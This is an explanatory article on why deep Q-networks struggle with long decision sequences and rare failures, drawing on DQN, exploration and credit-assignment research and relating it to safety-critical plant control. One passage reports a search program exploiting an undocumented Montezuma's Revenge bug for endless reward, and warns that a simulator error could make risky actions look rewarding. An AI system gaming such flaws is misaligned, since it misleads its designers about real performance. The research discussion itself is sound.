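# Why deep Q-networks struggle with long sequences of decisions, and what that means for safety-critical control

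## How a deep Q-network learns a sequence of decisions

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates how much future reward each available action will bring. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by making them and observing what follows. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind introduced the method in 2013 with a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. DQN works well when the consequences of an action follow soon after it and mistakes do little harm. It often fails when success takes hundreds of correct decisions in a row, or when the outcome that matters most is a rare disaster. Controlling machinery, vehicles or power plants can involve both difficulties.

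### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning treats a decision problem as a loop. At each step, a program called the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks one of the available actions. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then returns a new state and a number called the reward. A pump controller might receive temperature and vibration readings as its state, choose between running for another hour and stopping for service, and receive a small reward for each hour of output. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point.

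A good policy earns a high total over the whole episode, even if some single steps pay nothing. The usual measure of that total is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the final reward is 1 and γ = 0.99, so an agent that reaches the goal in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has a return of 0.84.

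The discount factor also limits how far ahead the agent's decisions can account for consequences. Rewards carry little weight beyond roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, called the effective horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. In another of Murphy's examples, the agent makes ten decisions a second with γ = 0.95, which gives a horizon of two seconds. A consequence ten seconds away would keep about 0.6% of its weight, however serious it was.

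### The Q-value and its update

The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then takes the best actions from then on. An agent with correct Q-values can simply choose the action with the highest value in its current state, without planning ahead or having a model of its surroundings.

Correct Q-values obey a relation that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

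Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and E is the average over random outcomes. The equation reduces the problem of valuing an entire future to a single step, because an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

Q-learning turns this relation into a procedure. The agent starts with arbitrary values, and after each step it corrects one of them:

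Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The whole bracket is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the target and the current value. The learning rate η sets how much of that gap each update closes. Because the target itself contains an estimate, Q-learning updates one estimate toward another, which is called bootstrapping.

Murphy works through the procedure on a chain of three states, S1, S2 and S3. The action "down" moves the agent toward the goal and "up" moves it away. Going down from S3 reaches the goal, pays 1 and ends the episode, while going up from S1 ends the episode with nothing. All Q-values start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. In the first episode the agent wanders, and every update gives 0 until the final move. That move has a target of 1, since no state follows it, so Q(S3, down) becomes 1. In the second episode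 the agent goes straight down. The update for S1 still gives 0, because nothing in S2 has any value yet. At S2, the best Q-value in the next state is now 1:

Q(S2, down) ← 0 + 1 × [ 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 ] = 0.9

In the third episode, Q(S1, down) becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The values 0.81, 0.9 and 1 are correct, and further practice does not change them. It took three episodes for a single reward to affect a decision two steps before it.

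The same chain shows why the discount factor must be chosen carefully. With γ = 0, only the last move has any value, so the agent has no reason to prefer down in S1 or S2. With γ = 1, a detour through S1 still leads to the goal, so both actions in S2 are worth 1 and the Q-values give no basis for choosing the direct route.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the procedure finds the correct values with probability 1 if the agent repeatedly tries all actions in all states, each Q-value has its own entry, as in a table, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof does not require the agent to follow the policy it is learning about. The agent can act poorly, or learn from another controller's records, and still arrive at the values of the best policy. Learning about one policy from data that another policy generated is called off-policy learning.

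### What the deep version adds

A table of Q-values is impractical for most real problems. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used the last four screen images as the state, each 84 by 84 grey pixels. Almost no such state occurs twice, so the agent would almost never revisit an entry in the table. A DQN replaces the table with a neural network whose adjustable numbers, the weights w, determine all the Q-values together. Experience in one state then changes the estimates for similar states, which makes the method useful but also causes much of its trouble.

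The Atari network was small by current standards, with two layers of image filters, one layer of 256 units, and one output for each action. Each game had 4 to 18 actions, and a single pass through the network gave all their Q-values. The now standard form of training repeats the following steps.

1. The agent acts ε-greedily. With probability ε it takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value.
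2. It stores the transition, meaning the state, the action, the reward and the next state, in a replay buffer.
3. The training program draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer.
4. For each transition in the batch, it computes the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) with an older copy of the network, the target network. If the episode ended at that step, the target is just r.
5. It takes a gradient step, a small change to the weights of the main network that moves the Q-values in the batch closer to their targets.
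6. At intervals it refreshes the target network by copying the current weights into it.

The quantity that the gradient step reduces is the loss, the average squared TD error:

L(w) = average of [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′; w⁻) − Q(s, a; w) ]²

Here w⁻ stands for the weights of the target network. The gradient step treats the target as a constant, so it moves the estimate toward the target. A low loss therefore means that the network's estimates are close to its own targets, but the Q-values may still be wrong because the targets may be wrong.

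Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for the replay buffer. First, the agent can use each transition in many updates, so it learns more from the same experience. Second, successive moments in a game look much alike, so training on them in order gives the network a long run of nearly identical examples. Random sampling breaks up these runs. Third, the agent's current estimates affect which data it collects next. If moving left looks best, the new examples come mostly from the left side of the screen. If the estimates then shift to favour moving right, the examples shift too, and the weights can oscillate or diverge. Mixing data from many past policies reduces this instability. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN's performance deteriorated severely when the DeepMind team switched replay off.

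Without the target network, every change to the weights would also shift the targets, which Murphy describes as the network "chasing its own tail". Holding the targets still for a while makes each stretch of training more like an ordinary fitting problem, which reduces the instability but does not remove it. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a common pitfall the assumption that neural networks will converge because the table version does.

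In 2013, Mnih and colleagues trained for 10 million frames, kept the most recent million in the buffer and drew batches of 32. They lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and held it there, so one action in ten was still random late in training. They also clipped every gain to +1 and every loss to −1, which let the same settings work across games with very different scores. They acknowledged that the agent could then no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. This matters little in a game, but a pump controller trained this way would receive the same penalty for wrecking the machine as for an unnecessary service visit.

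Later variants changed parts of the original method. *Double DQN* reduces the overestimation caused by taking a maximum over noisy estimates. Multi-step versions use n-step returns, which add up several observed rewards before using an estimate for the rest. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) replaced uniform random sampling with sampling that favours transitions with large TD errors, and beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

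### Origins and present use

The ingredients are much older than the Atari results. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, and sketched the convergence proof that the 1992 paper completed. That same year, Long-Ji Lin proposed experience replay and combined it with Q-learning and a simple neural network. Other researchers then showed that Q-learning could diverge with such networks, and most researchers turned to linear approximations, which had better guarantees. Martin Riedmiller returned to neural networks in 2005 with neural fitted Q iteration, which refits the network to all the stored data in every round and so needs more computation as the data grow. The 2013 Atari paper, which Riedmiller co-wrote, used small random batches instead. Its program outperformed all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert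 on three. The version that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015 added the separate target network. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, it beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of 49 games and exceeded 75% of a professional player's level on more than half of the games.

Today Q-learning shares the field with policy-gradient methods, which skip the detour through Q-values and adjust the policy directly. The best known is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Its network outputs a probability for each action. The agent plays for a while with the current policy, and the training program then estimates each action's advantage A, the amount by which the action did better or worse than the policy's average in that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. To prevent a lucky streak from changing the policy too far at once, PPO looks at the ratio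 ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. With c = 0.2, a successful action that the old policy took half the time brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.6. After a few such updates, PPO discards the data and collects more with the new policy.

The choice between PPO and Q-learning depends mostly on the type of actions and how hard it is to collect data. PPO easily handles continuous actions, such as a steering angle, whereas Q-learning has to find the maximum value over all possible actions at every update. Policy-gradient methods also provably reach at least a local optimum for many kinds of policy, though Murphy notes that their noisy gradients can make them slow. Q-learning has an advantage when there are only a few possible actions and experience is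 scarce, because it can reuse old data. Murphy reports that, as of 2024, a descendant of DQN had the best result on a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps of Atari play. The ability to reuse data would also appeal to a plant operator who has years of logs and wants to run few experiments.

### The combination lock

The combination lock is a toy problem that isolates the difficulty of long sequences. It consists of a row of H states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent to the next state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start to try again. The correct action varies from state to state, so the agent cannot reach the end by repeating one action. In the last state, the correct action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other reward is 0.

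The correct Q-values follow from the Bellman equation. In state k, the right action is worth γ^(H−k) because the reward comes H − k steps later. The wrong action is worth γ^H in every state because it leads back to the first state. For a lock of three states with γ = 0.9, the right actions are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1, as in Murphy's chain, and the wrong actions are all worth 0.729. The difference is much smaller in the first state of a 100-state lock with γ = 0.99, where the right action is worth 0.370 and the wrong one 0.366.

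### What makes control safety-critical

A wrong action in the combination lock only wastes time. Control is safety-critical when a wrong action can injure people or destroy equipment, and this changes the learning problem. Failures are rare because engineers design the system to avoid them, so months of ordinary operation may contain no failures to learn from. The loss from one failure can exceed all the small savings that led up to it. Failures are also often irreversible. A turbine that has thrown a blade does not return to its starting state, as an Atari game does after a loss.

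Trials on the real system are limited too. The 2013 Atari experiments used 10 million frames, which is at least 46 hours of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A computer can simulate that play quickly and without risk, but ten million hourly decisions about a real pump would take more than 1,100 years. Murphy notes that value-based and policy-gradient methods may both need very many interactions to find a good policy, which is a problem wherever real interactions are expensive.

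The convergence theorem for the table version requires the agent to try every action repeatedly in every state. On a system that can hurt people, meeting this requirement would mean repeatedly taking actions that cause accidents.

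## Finding the right sequence by trial and error

In the combination lock, a DQN agent receives a reward of 0 at every step until it first reaches the end, so its replay buffer contains only zero rewards before then. A network that outputs 0 for every action fits this data perfectly, because each target is 0 + γ × 0 and the TD error and loss are therefore 0. More training on the same data can't help the agent distinguish right actions from wrong ones, so it must first reach the end by chance.

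### How long luck takes

An agent that acts at random in a lock of 20 states gets all 20 actions right with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. Half the attempts end at the first action and a quarter at the second, so the average attempt lasts about two steps. For a lock of H states, the expected time to the first success is exactly 2^(H+1) − 2 steps, which is 2,097,150 for H = 20. At one decision an hour, a pump controller would need about 240 years. Each additional state doubles the wait. For H = 100, a simulator running a million steps a second would need about 80 quadrillion years.

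ε-greedy exploration does not rescue the agent, because it mostly follows the current Q-values and these are arbitrary before the first reward. In problems with a single decision, ε-greedy comes with a useful limit on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the combination lock to show that this limit disappears in longer problems. The agent has to guess all H actions at once, and its regret grows exponentially with H. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) even found that a DQN did best on a version of the lock with random exploration cut almost to nothing. In that version, half of the actions at each level led to a dead end, and uniformly random play again had about a one-in-a-million chance at H = 20.

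The lock is hard only for an agent that keeps no record of what it has tried. Suppose an agent remembers each wrong action and always walks back to the furthest state it has reached. On average it guesses wrong in half of the states, and each wrong guess in state k adds k steps, including the walk back. For H = 20 the expected total is 20 + ½(1 + 2 + … + 20) = 125 steps, compared with 2.1 million for random play. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes a similar shortcut for a related puzzle and notes that it works only for that puzzle. The paper uses the term "deep exploration" for the general ability to choose an action partly for the information it will make available several steps later.

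ε-greedy remained the common choice anyway. As *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) explains, it needs no strong assumptions about the task and leaves every sequence of actions possible, although some have a vanishingly small probability. The paper's own variant holds an exploratory action for several steps. That helps an agent cross open ground, but does little in a lock where the right action keeps changing.

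### Slips in a sequence the agent already knows

Random exploration also interrupts sequences that the agent has already learned. An agent with perfect Q-values for a 100-state lock that still explores with ε = 0.1 takes a wrong action with probability 0.05 per step, because half of its random actions are wrong. It completes the lock with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An average attempt ends after some 20 steps, so the replay buffer fills with early states and contains very few states near the end. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises the success rate to about 61%, but the agent then rarely tries anything new.

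On a real plant, each of those slips affects the equipment. An hourly pump controller with two actions and ε = 0.1 would take an action it already rates as worse about once every 20 hours. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) saw the effect on a physical motorized cart that has to swing up a pole and keep it balanced. With ε = 0.05, the pole regularly fell during 20-second training runs, although the same policies could balance it for several minutes without the random actions.

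### Montezuma's Revenge and directed exploration

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test of exploration. The player has to climb down ladders and get past a rolling skull to fetch a key before scoring any points. The DQN of 2015 scored close to zero. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists it among four games that defeated DQN and many of its successors. *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall* required extensive exploration, while *Solaris* and *Skiing* were difficult because the agent had to connect rewards with much earlier actions.

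One remedy is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In random network distillation (RND), a network learns to predict the output of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. The first network's errors are small for familiar images and large for new ones, so they can serve as the bonus. DeepMind's Agent57 combined a bonus for states new to all of training with one for states new within the episode. It also adjusted how much to explore and how far ahead to weigh rewards. In 2020 it became the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

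A bonus can also reward irrelevant novelty. Puigdomènech and colleagues note that an agent on a busy street can collect bonuses while standing still if it treats every visual change as a new state. A pump agent could likewise collect bonuses from a noisy vibration sensor. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) instead bases the bonus on how much predictions improve with learning, since they cannot improve on pure noise. The method reached meaningful scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. According to the paper, most bonus methods still fail to score in the game at all.

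Separating the search for a successful path from the training of a policy produced much higher scores. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, ran 128 copies of the game with mostly random actions. Whenever a copy lost a life, the program replaced it with a duplicate of the best survivor, ranked by score and then by how unfamiliar its situation was. In the 20-state lock, restarting from the furthest saved state reduces the average number of steps from 125 to 30 for an agent that remembers its mistakes. After the search, the program trained a policy with PPO, starting near the end of a successful path and gradually moving the start back to the beginning.

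The resulting policies averaged 196,312 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Go-Explore, an earlier search method, had reached 43,791, and RND 8,152. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the ranking by unfamiliarity, the search failed to finish the first level. The final training took 15 to 20 billion frames, or eight to eleven years of continuous play.

Other researchers keep the agent consistent for a whole episode instead of adding random single steps. Bootstrapped DQN trains an ensemble of networks on different samples of the data. Their value estimates tend to be similar for familiar states and different for unfamiliar ones. The agent picks one network at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. If that network overrates an unvisited region, the agent travels all the way there.

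*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) compares exploration methods on DeepSea, a grid puzzle that requires 20 correct actions in a row, where one wrong action puts the goal out of reach for the rest of the episode. In ten runs of 10,000 episodes each, an ordinary DQN never found the goal. An ensemble of 20 networks, each with a fixed random network added to keep its estimates diverse, needed 5,210 episodes on average to settle on the right policy. Vashishtha's method needed 602 with a single network. It mixes invented transitions with random positive rewards into the training data, which keeps the estimated values of unvisited states high. Without the invented transitions, the method never found the goal.

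The invented transitions draw on a complete list of the puzzle's 400 states, and no such list exists for a real plant. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also reports practical difficulties in getting deep networks to represent their uncertainty reliably and carry it from one state to the next. By 2026, learning agents could learn long sequences without intermediate rewards, but the best results depended on saved game states, billions of frames or small artificial worlds.

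### What one demonstration is worth

Showing the agent a success can take much less training than waiting for it to find one. The cart experiments by Lange and colleagues allow a direct comparison. Their learning program, NFQ2.0, is a modernized form of neural fitted Q iteration, the forerunner of DQN. A variant with DQN's network layout learned about equally well. The agent chose twenty times a second whether to drive the cart left, drive it right or stop. The pole started out hanging down, and good policies needed 60 to 70 steps to bring it upright. The program counted penalties instead of rewards, which doesn't change the method.

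In the main experiment, the penalty fell gradually as the pole rose, a form of reward shaping. All five runs produced a good policy within 120 episodes, or about 40 minutes of movement. Lange and colleagues then made the penalty the same at every step until the pole was nearly upright and the cart was near the middle of the track. Four runs first reached that goal around episodes 45, 70, 145 and 210. The fifth never reached it in 300 episodes and learned nothing useful. Finally, they kept the constant penalty and added one recorded episode of a good policy to the initial training data.

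| Training set-up | Runs that learned the task | Episode of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual cost | 5 of 5 | 93 on average |
| Plain cost | 4 of 5 | 162 on average, successful runs only |
| Plain cost and one demonstration | 2 of 2 | 72 and 107 |

Two runs with a demonstration are too few to give a reliable average, but the learning curves still show that the main delay was in finding the goal and that one demonstration removed it. With the plain cost, a run made no progress until the pole first reached the goal, and its costs then dropped quickly. The policies from the successful runs swung the pole up about as fast as the others.

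Many plants could supply such an example because an operator or an existing controller already runs them. The method is less useful for a task that nobody can yet perform. A more important limitation for safety is that a record of successful operation contains no accidents.

### Failures as training data

A Q-learning agent normally learns to avoid a failure by experiencing it. It lowers its estimate of a dangerous action's value only after the training data includes the penalty for that action or for one that the network treats as similar. The cart agent learned to stay away from the ends of the track by running into them, typically between six and twelve times per run. Collisions were more frequent when Lange and colleagues left out a zone of higher penalty just before the ends. The machine's built-in stops protected it from damage, so each collision only ended the episode. If an agent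 needed as many examples to learn to avoid destroying a turbine, it would destroy six to twelve turbines.

Better exploration can make this conflict worse. The states that lead up to an accident are unfamiliar because operators avoid them. A novelty bonus therefore rewards the agent for entering them, and a method that treats unvisited states as promising steers the agent towards them until it has seen the result. Engineers can block known hazards with a shield, a monitor that overrides unsafe actions, but the agent then gets no experience of the states those actions would lead to.

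An agent guided toward the goal fails less often and so learns less about failure. Late in training, some of the cart policies hit the end of the track or failed to swing up the pole, mostly in episodes that began close to the end. Lange and colleagues suspected that the gradual cost had drawn the agent toward the middle before it had learned to handle the edges. They suggested starting more training episodes near the ends if an application required reliable behaviour there. This is easy on the cart, but on a chemical reactor it would mean repeatedly bringing the process close to its limits.

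### Exploring in a simulator

Engineers usually let the agent fail in a simulator, where the program can restart from any saved state. They can also begin episodes moments before a failure, so that an event that might happen at the plant once in ten years appears thousands of times in the training data. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage version for biological production processes, where real data are very expensive. The policy first trains at length on an approximate model and then adapts to the plant's true behaviour. It outperformed a nonlinear form of model predictive control, an established method that plans ahead with an explicit model.

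Training in a simulator works only as far as the simulator is accurate. In the simulated cart, each command takes effect at once, but on the real one, about 100 milliseconds pass before the sensors register any effect, which is the time of two decisions. In the simulation, an agent needs only the current positions and speeds. When Lange and colleagues gave the agent on the real cart only its current readings, it never learned to keep the pole up. It did learn when they added the readings and the action from one step earlier.

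They could see that something was wrong because the pole fell over. A simulator's error about a rare failure may be harder to notice. If a simulated bearing survives an overload that would destroy a real one, the agent learns to treat the overload as safe, and further tests in the same simulator won't reveal the mistake.

A thorough search is also good at finding errors that yield reward. Mhammedi and Cohan's program found a previously undocumented bug in *Montezuma's Revenge*. By jumping from a rope onto a certain platform, the player could trade a key for points, wait for the key to reappear and repeat this forever. The researchers had to write a detector for that jump and treat it as a death, because the endless reward kept the search stuck on one level. In a plant simulator, an error could make a risky action look rewarding, and a policy that exploited it could be mistaken for a clever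 one.

Further training on the plant can correct errors that show up in ordinary operation. Bloor and colleagues cite a controller that used reinforcement learning to keep updating its process model as a catalyst lost activity. Correcting an error about an accident this way would require the accident to happen at the plant.

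## Carrying reward back to the decisions that earned it

Once the replay buffer contains a success or a failure, the agent still has to work out which earlier decisions caused it. This problem is called credit assignment, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) defines as estimating from experience how an action influences an outcome. In one of the survey's examples, the agent must pick up a key that later opens a door with a reward behind it. An inexperienced agent may wander for hundreds of steps between picking up the key and opening the door. Those steps are closer in time to the reward than the pickup is, but they contributed nothing to it.

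Finding a success and learning from it are separate problems. Pignatelli and colleagues attribute an agent's failure to credit assignment when the agent fails even though its data contain enough successes. It is still an open question how many successes are enough. Delay makes credit assignment harder because the number of possible explanations for an outcome grows with the number of decisions before it.

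Q-values are a simple measure of credit. Q-learning finds them by working backward from the reward one step at a time, which is slow when the sequence of decisions is long.

### One transition per refresh

In Murphy's chain of three states, a reward took three episodes to affect a decision two steps before it. A DQN's target network slows this down further. Suppose the buffer holds one complete successful run and each state has its own Q-values, as in a table. All values start at 0, so only the final transition has a target above 0. The transition before it keeps a target of 0, however long the program trains, until the target network is refreshed and includes the final transition's new Q-value. Value therefore moves back at most one transition per refresh.

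The 2015 DQN refreshed its target network every 10,000 updates, and *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) kept that setting for its own Atari experiments. If each refresh moves the reward's value back one step, reaching the first decision in a 500-step chain takes 499 refreshes, or about 5 million updates. At 1,000 updates a second, this takes less than an hour and a half, but the Atari program also takes four new actions per update, or 20 million in total. Unless the agent repeats the successful run, a buffer of a million transitions would lose it after about 25 refreshes, when the value had moved back only about 25 steps.

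Shorter intervals between refreshes move value faster but can make training fail. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) treats each interval as one attempt to apply the Bellman equation to all the Q-values, with longer intervals making the attempt more accurate. In experiments with a small grid world and a simulated lunar lander, training sometimes failed entirely with short intervals, progressed quickly and then stalled with medium ones, and succeeded slowly with long ones. For the table version, the paper proves that gradually lengthening the intervals is better than keeping them constant. Even a rough update moves the values in the right direction early in training, but later updates need more precision. With γ = 0.99, the paper's schedule makes each interval about 0.7% longer than the one before.

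A neural network can carry value back more than one transition per refresh because an update for one state also changes the estimates for similar states. If the sensor readings ten minutes before a success look much like those at the success, the network will give both states similar values.

Prioritized replay can also make value estimates less accurate when a neural network is used. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) used a simple form of it to estimate the values of a random policy on a chain of 50 states, with a reward only at the right-hand end. When the values were stored in a table, value moved back through the chain faster than with uniform sampling. With a neural network, the error first rose sharply. Panahi and colleagues suspect that too much training on the final transition also raised the estimates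 for nearby states, and that the resulting large TD errors drew more training to those states and spread the overestimate along the chain. Refreshing a target network only every 500 steps reduced the spike in error, but value also moved back more slowly.

None of the prioritized methods consistently beat uniform replay when the agent had to learn which actions to take. With a neural network on the same chain, the results overlapped widely even across 50 runs. The success of prioritized replay on Atari games therefore doesn't show that it solves the problem of delayed reward in general.

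Another old idea is to replay an episode backward from its end. In Murphy's chain, one backward pass through a single successful episode gives the correct values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. This works because each update uses the value the previous one just produced. With a frozen target network, the new value isn't available until the next refresh, so changing the replay order cannot remove the limit.

### How small the signal becomes

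Even after value has reached the start of a long chain, the right and wrong actions there may differ only slightly in value. In the first state of a 300-step combination lock with γ = 0.99, the right action is worth 0.99²⁹⁹, or 0.0495, and the wrong one 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.0490. The gap is about 0.0005, compared with 0.95 in the last state.

A network that has to represent both gaps will fit the larger one first, because the loss squares each error. An error of 0.0005 is enough to reverse the ranking in the first state, but its square is only 0.00000025. In the last state, an error the size of the gap has a square of about 0.9, more than three million times as large. Training can therefore bring the loss very close to zero while the network still ranks the early actions wrongly.

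The gap in the lock is so small partly because a wrong action in the first state delays the agent by only one step. If that action made the goal unreachable, its value would be 0 and the gap would be 0.0495, about a hundred times as large. In this respect, a mistake with permanent effects is easier to learn from, provided the data contain its consequences.

Discounting also shrinks the penalty for a distant failure. Suppose that skipping an oil change on a pump saves 10 units but causes a failure 500 hours later, with a penalty of 1,000 units. With hourly decisions and γ = 0.99, the penalty counts as 1,000 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 6.6. An agent with perfect Q-values would skip the oil change, and more training would not help, because skipping is the best policy under that discount factor. With γ = 0.999, the penalty counts as about 606 and the agent would change the oil.

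### What a higher discount factor costs

Setting γ close to 1 makes learning slower and noisier. If each refresh applied the Bellman equation exactly, it would multiply the largest remaining error by at most γ. Guaranteeing a 99% reduction would then take about 460 refreshes with γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 with γ = 0.999. The return also becomes more variable because later rewards count for more. If each reward carries independent noise with a variance of 1, the variance of the return in an endless task is 1/(1−γ²).

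| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a 1,000-unit penalty after 500 steps | 6.6 | 606 |
| Gap in the first state of a 300-step lock | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| Refreshes that guarantee a 99% smaller error | about 460 | about 4,600 |
| Variance of the return with noisy rewards | 50 | 500 |

The higher discount factor greatly increases the weight of the distant penalty but barely changes the gap in the lock. That gap peaks at 0.0012 when γ is about 0.997 and shrinks to zero at γ = 1, where a delay no longer reduces the return, so no choice of γ produces a large gap for the first decision in a long lock.

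The amount of data needed rises even faster than the number of refreshes. In Weissmann and colleagues' bound for the table version, the number of samples grows with the fifth power of 1/(1−γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies that number by 100,000 for the same absolute accuracy, or by 1,000 if the permitted error grows in proportion to the larger Q-values. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many real tasks will need far fewer samples. A higher γ also lets small errors build up more through repeated bootstrapping.

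An average-reward formulation removes the discount factor and maximizes the average reward per step over the long run. It subtracts that average, r̄, from each reward:

Q(s, a) = E[ r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) ]

The Q-value now measures how much better or worse than average the future will be after an action. A failure that carries a penalty of 1,000 units and happens once every 5,000 hours lowers the average reward by 0.2 units an hour, however long each failure takes to develop. This suits a plant that runs indefinitely and returns to service after repairs. It is less suitable for a disaster that can happen only once, because a single loss, however large, has no effect on an average taken over unlimited time. Convergence is also harder to prove, because the update no longer shrinks errors by a factor of γ.

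### Longer stretches of recorded reward

Another way to speed up learning is to use an n-step return as the target, which moves value back n steps at a time:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a′)

With n = 10, the 500-step chain needs about 50 refreshes, or half a million updates instead of 5 million. The target also depends less on the network's own estimates.

The drawback of a multi-step target is that it includes the consequences of whatever the recorded agent did next. In the three-state lock with γ = 0.9, the right action in the first state has a value of 0.81 and the wrong one 0.729. Suppose the buffer contains the right action followed by a mistake in the second state, which sent the agent back to the start. Even if all Q-values are correct, the two-step target for the right action is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66, so the later mistake makes the right action look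 worse than the wrong one. A one-step target would give the correct 0.81 because it uses the value of the best action in the second state.

Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) found in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* that n-step learning performed worse as n grew on a benchmark task in which a simulated humanoid has to get through a giant maze. Their method keeps the one-step target and uses the longer record only as a check. The check relies on the fact that, on average, acting optimally from now on cannot be worse than following the recorded actions for a while and acting optimally afterwards. If a recorded run implies a higher return than the current estimate for its first action, training raises that estimate. If a later estimate is so high that following the record would seem better than acting optimally from the start, training lowers the later estimate. Across simulated navigation and robot-arm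 tasks, the method consistently outperformed both one-step and n-step learning at a similar running time.

The inequality behind this check holds on average, but the program applies it to individual runs. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces a bias when outcomes are random. The bias is a safety problem because it can make risky actions look better than they are. If overloading a pump destroys it in one run out of a hundred, the other 99 runs all look better than the true average, and each can raise the estimated value of overloading.

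*Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the n-step target but gives more weight to results above the current estimate than to those below it. This reduces the underestimation caused by poor actions in the recorded data, but it too could favour lucky runs. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) is instead designed to limit the influence of unreliable, highly variable targets.

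### Traces and corrected returns

Eligibility traces don't require a fixed n. The program keeps a number called a trace for each pair of state and action. The trace rises when the agent takes that action in that state, then shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Each TD error changes all recent Q-values in proportion to their traces, so one reward can affect the values along a whole path at once. With λ = 0, this is ordinary one-step learning.

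The effect still fades quickly. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, an action 20 steps before the reward receives about 10% of the update, and an action 100 steps before it receives about 0.001%. A trace also depends only on how recently an action occurred, so in the key-and-door example, the last few steps of wandering would receive much more credit than picking up the key.

Like n-step returns, eligibility traces can lower the estimated value of a good action because of later mistakes. To prevent this, Watkins's version of Q-learning with traces resets them to zero whenever the agent takes an action other than the one with the highest Q-value. An agent with two actions and ε = 0.1 takes such an action about once every 20 steps, so a single update rarely carries credit back much further than that.

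A more general correction, importance sampling, weights each recorded step by the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's, then multiplies the weights along the sequence. If the recorded agent chose at random between two actions and the new policy always takes a particular one, each matching step doubles the weight and any mismatch sets it to 0. Over 20 steps, about one run in a million has a weight of about a million, and all the others have a weight of 0. The estimate is correct on average, but the agent would almost never see a run with a nonzero weight.

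Retrace avoids these extreme weights by capping each factor at 1. It uses the recorded rewards as long as the recorded actions match the new policy and returns to its own estimates when they diverge, which brings back some dependence on the target network. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared 20-step methods at target-network refresh intervals of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps and found that Retrace was more sensitive to the interval than uncorrected n-step Q-learning. Many such corrections also require the probability with which the recorded controller chose each action, which a human operator's logs don't contain.

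### Moving the reward itself

RUDDER, short for return decomposition for delayed rewards, moves the reward closer to the actions that caused it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) motivates the method with a theorem about delay. If all Q-values start at 0 and the only reward comes at the end, a decision i steps before the end receives its first update no earlier than episode i. That update equals the reward multiplied by ηⁱ⁺¹, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and i = 10, the update is a hundred-billionth of the reward. The paper concludes that the number of updates needed to correct the values grows exponentially with the delay.

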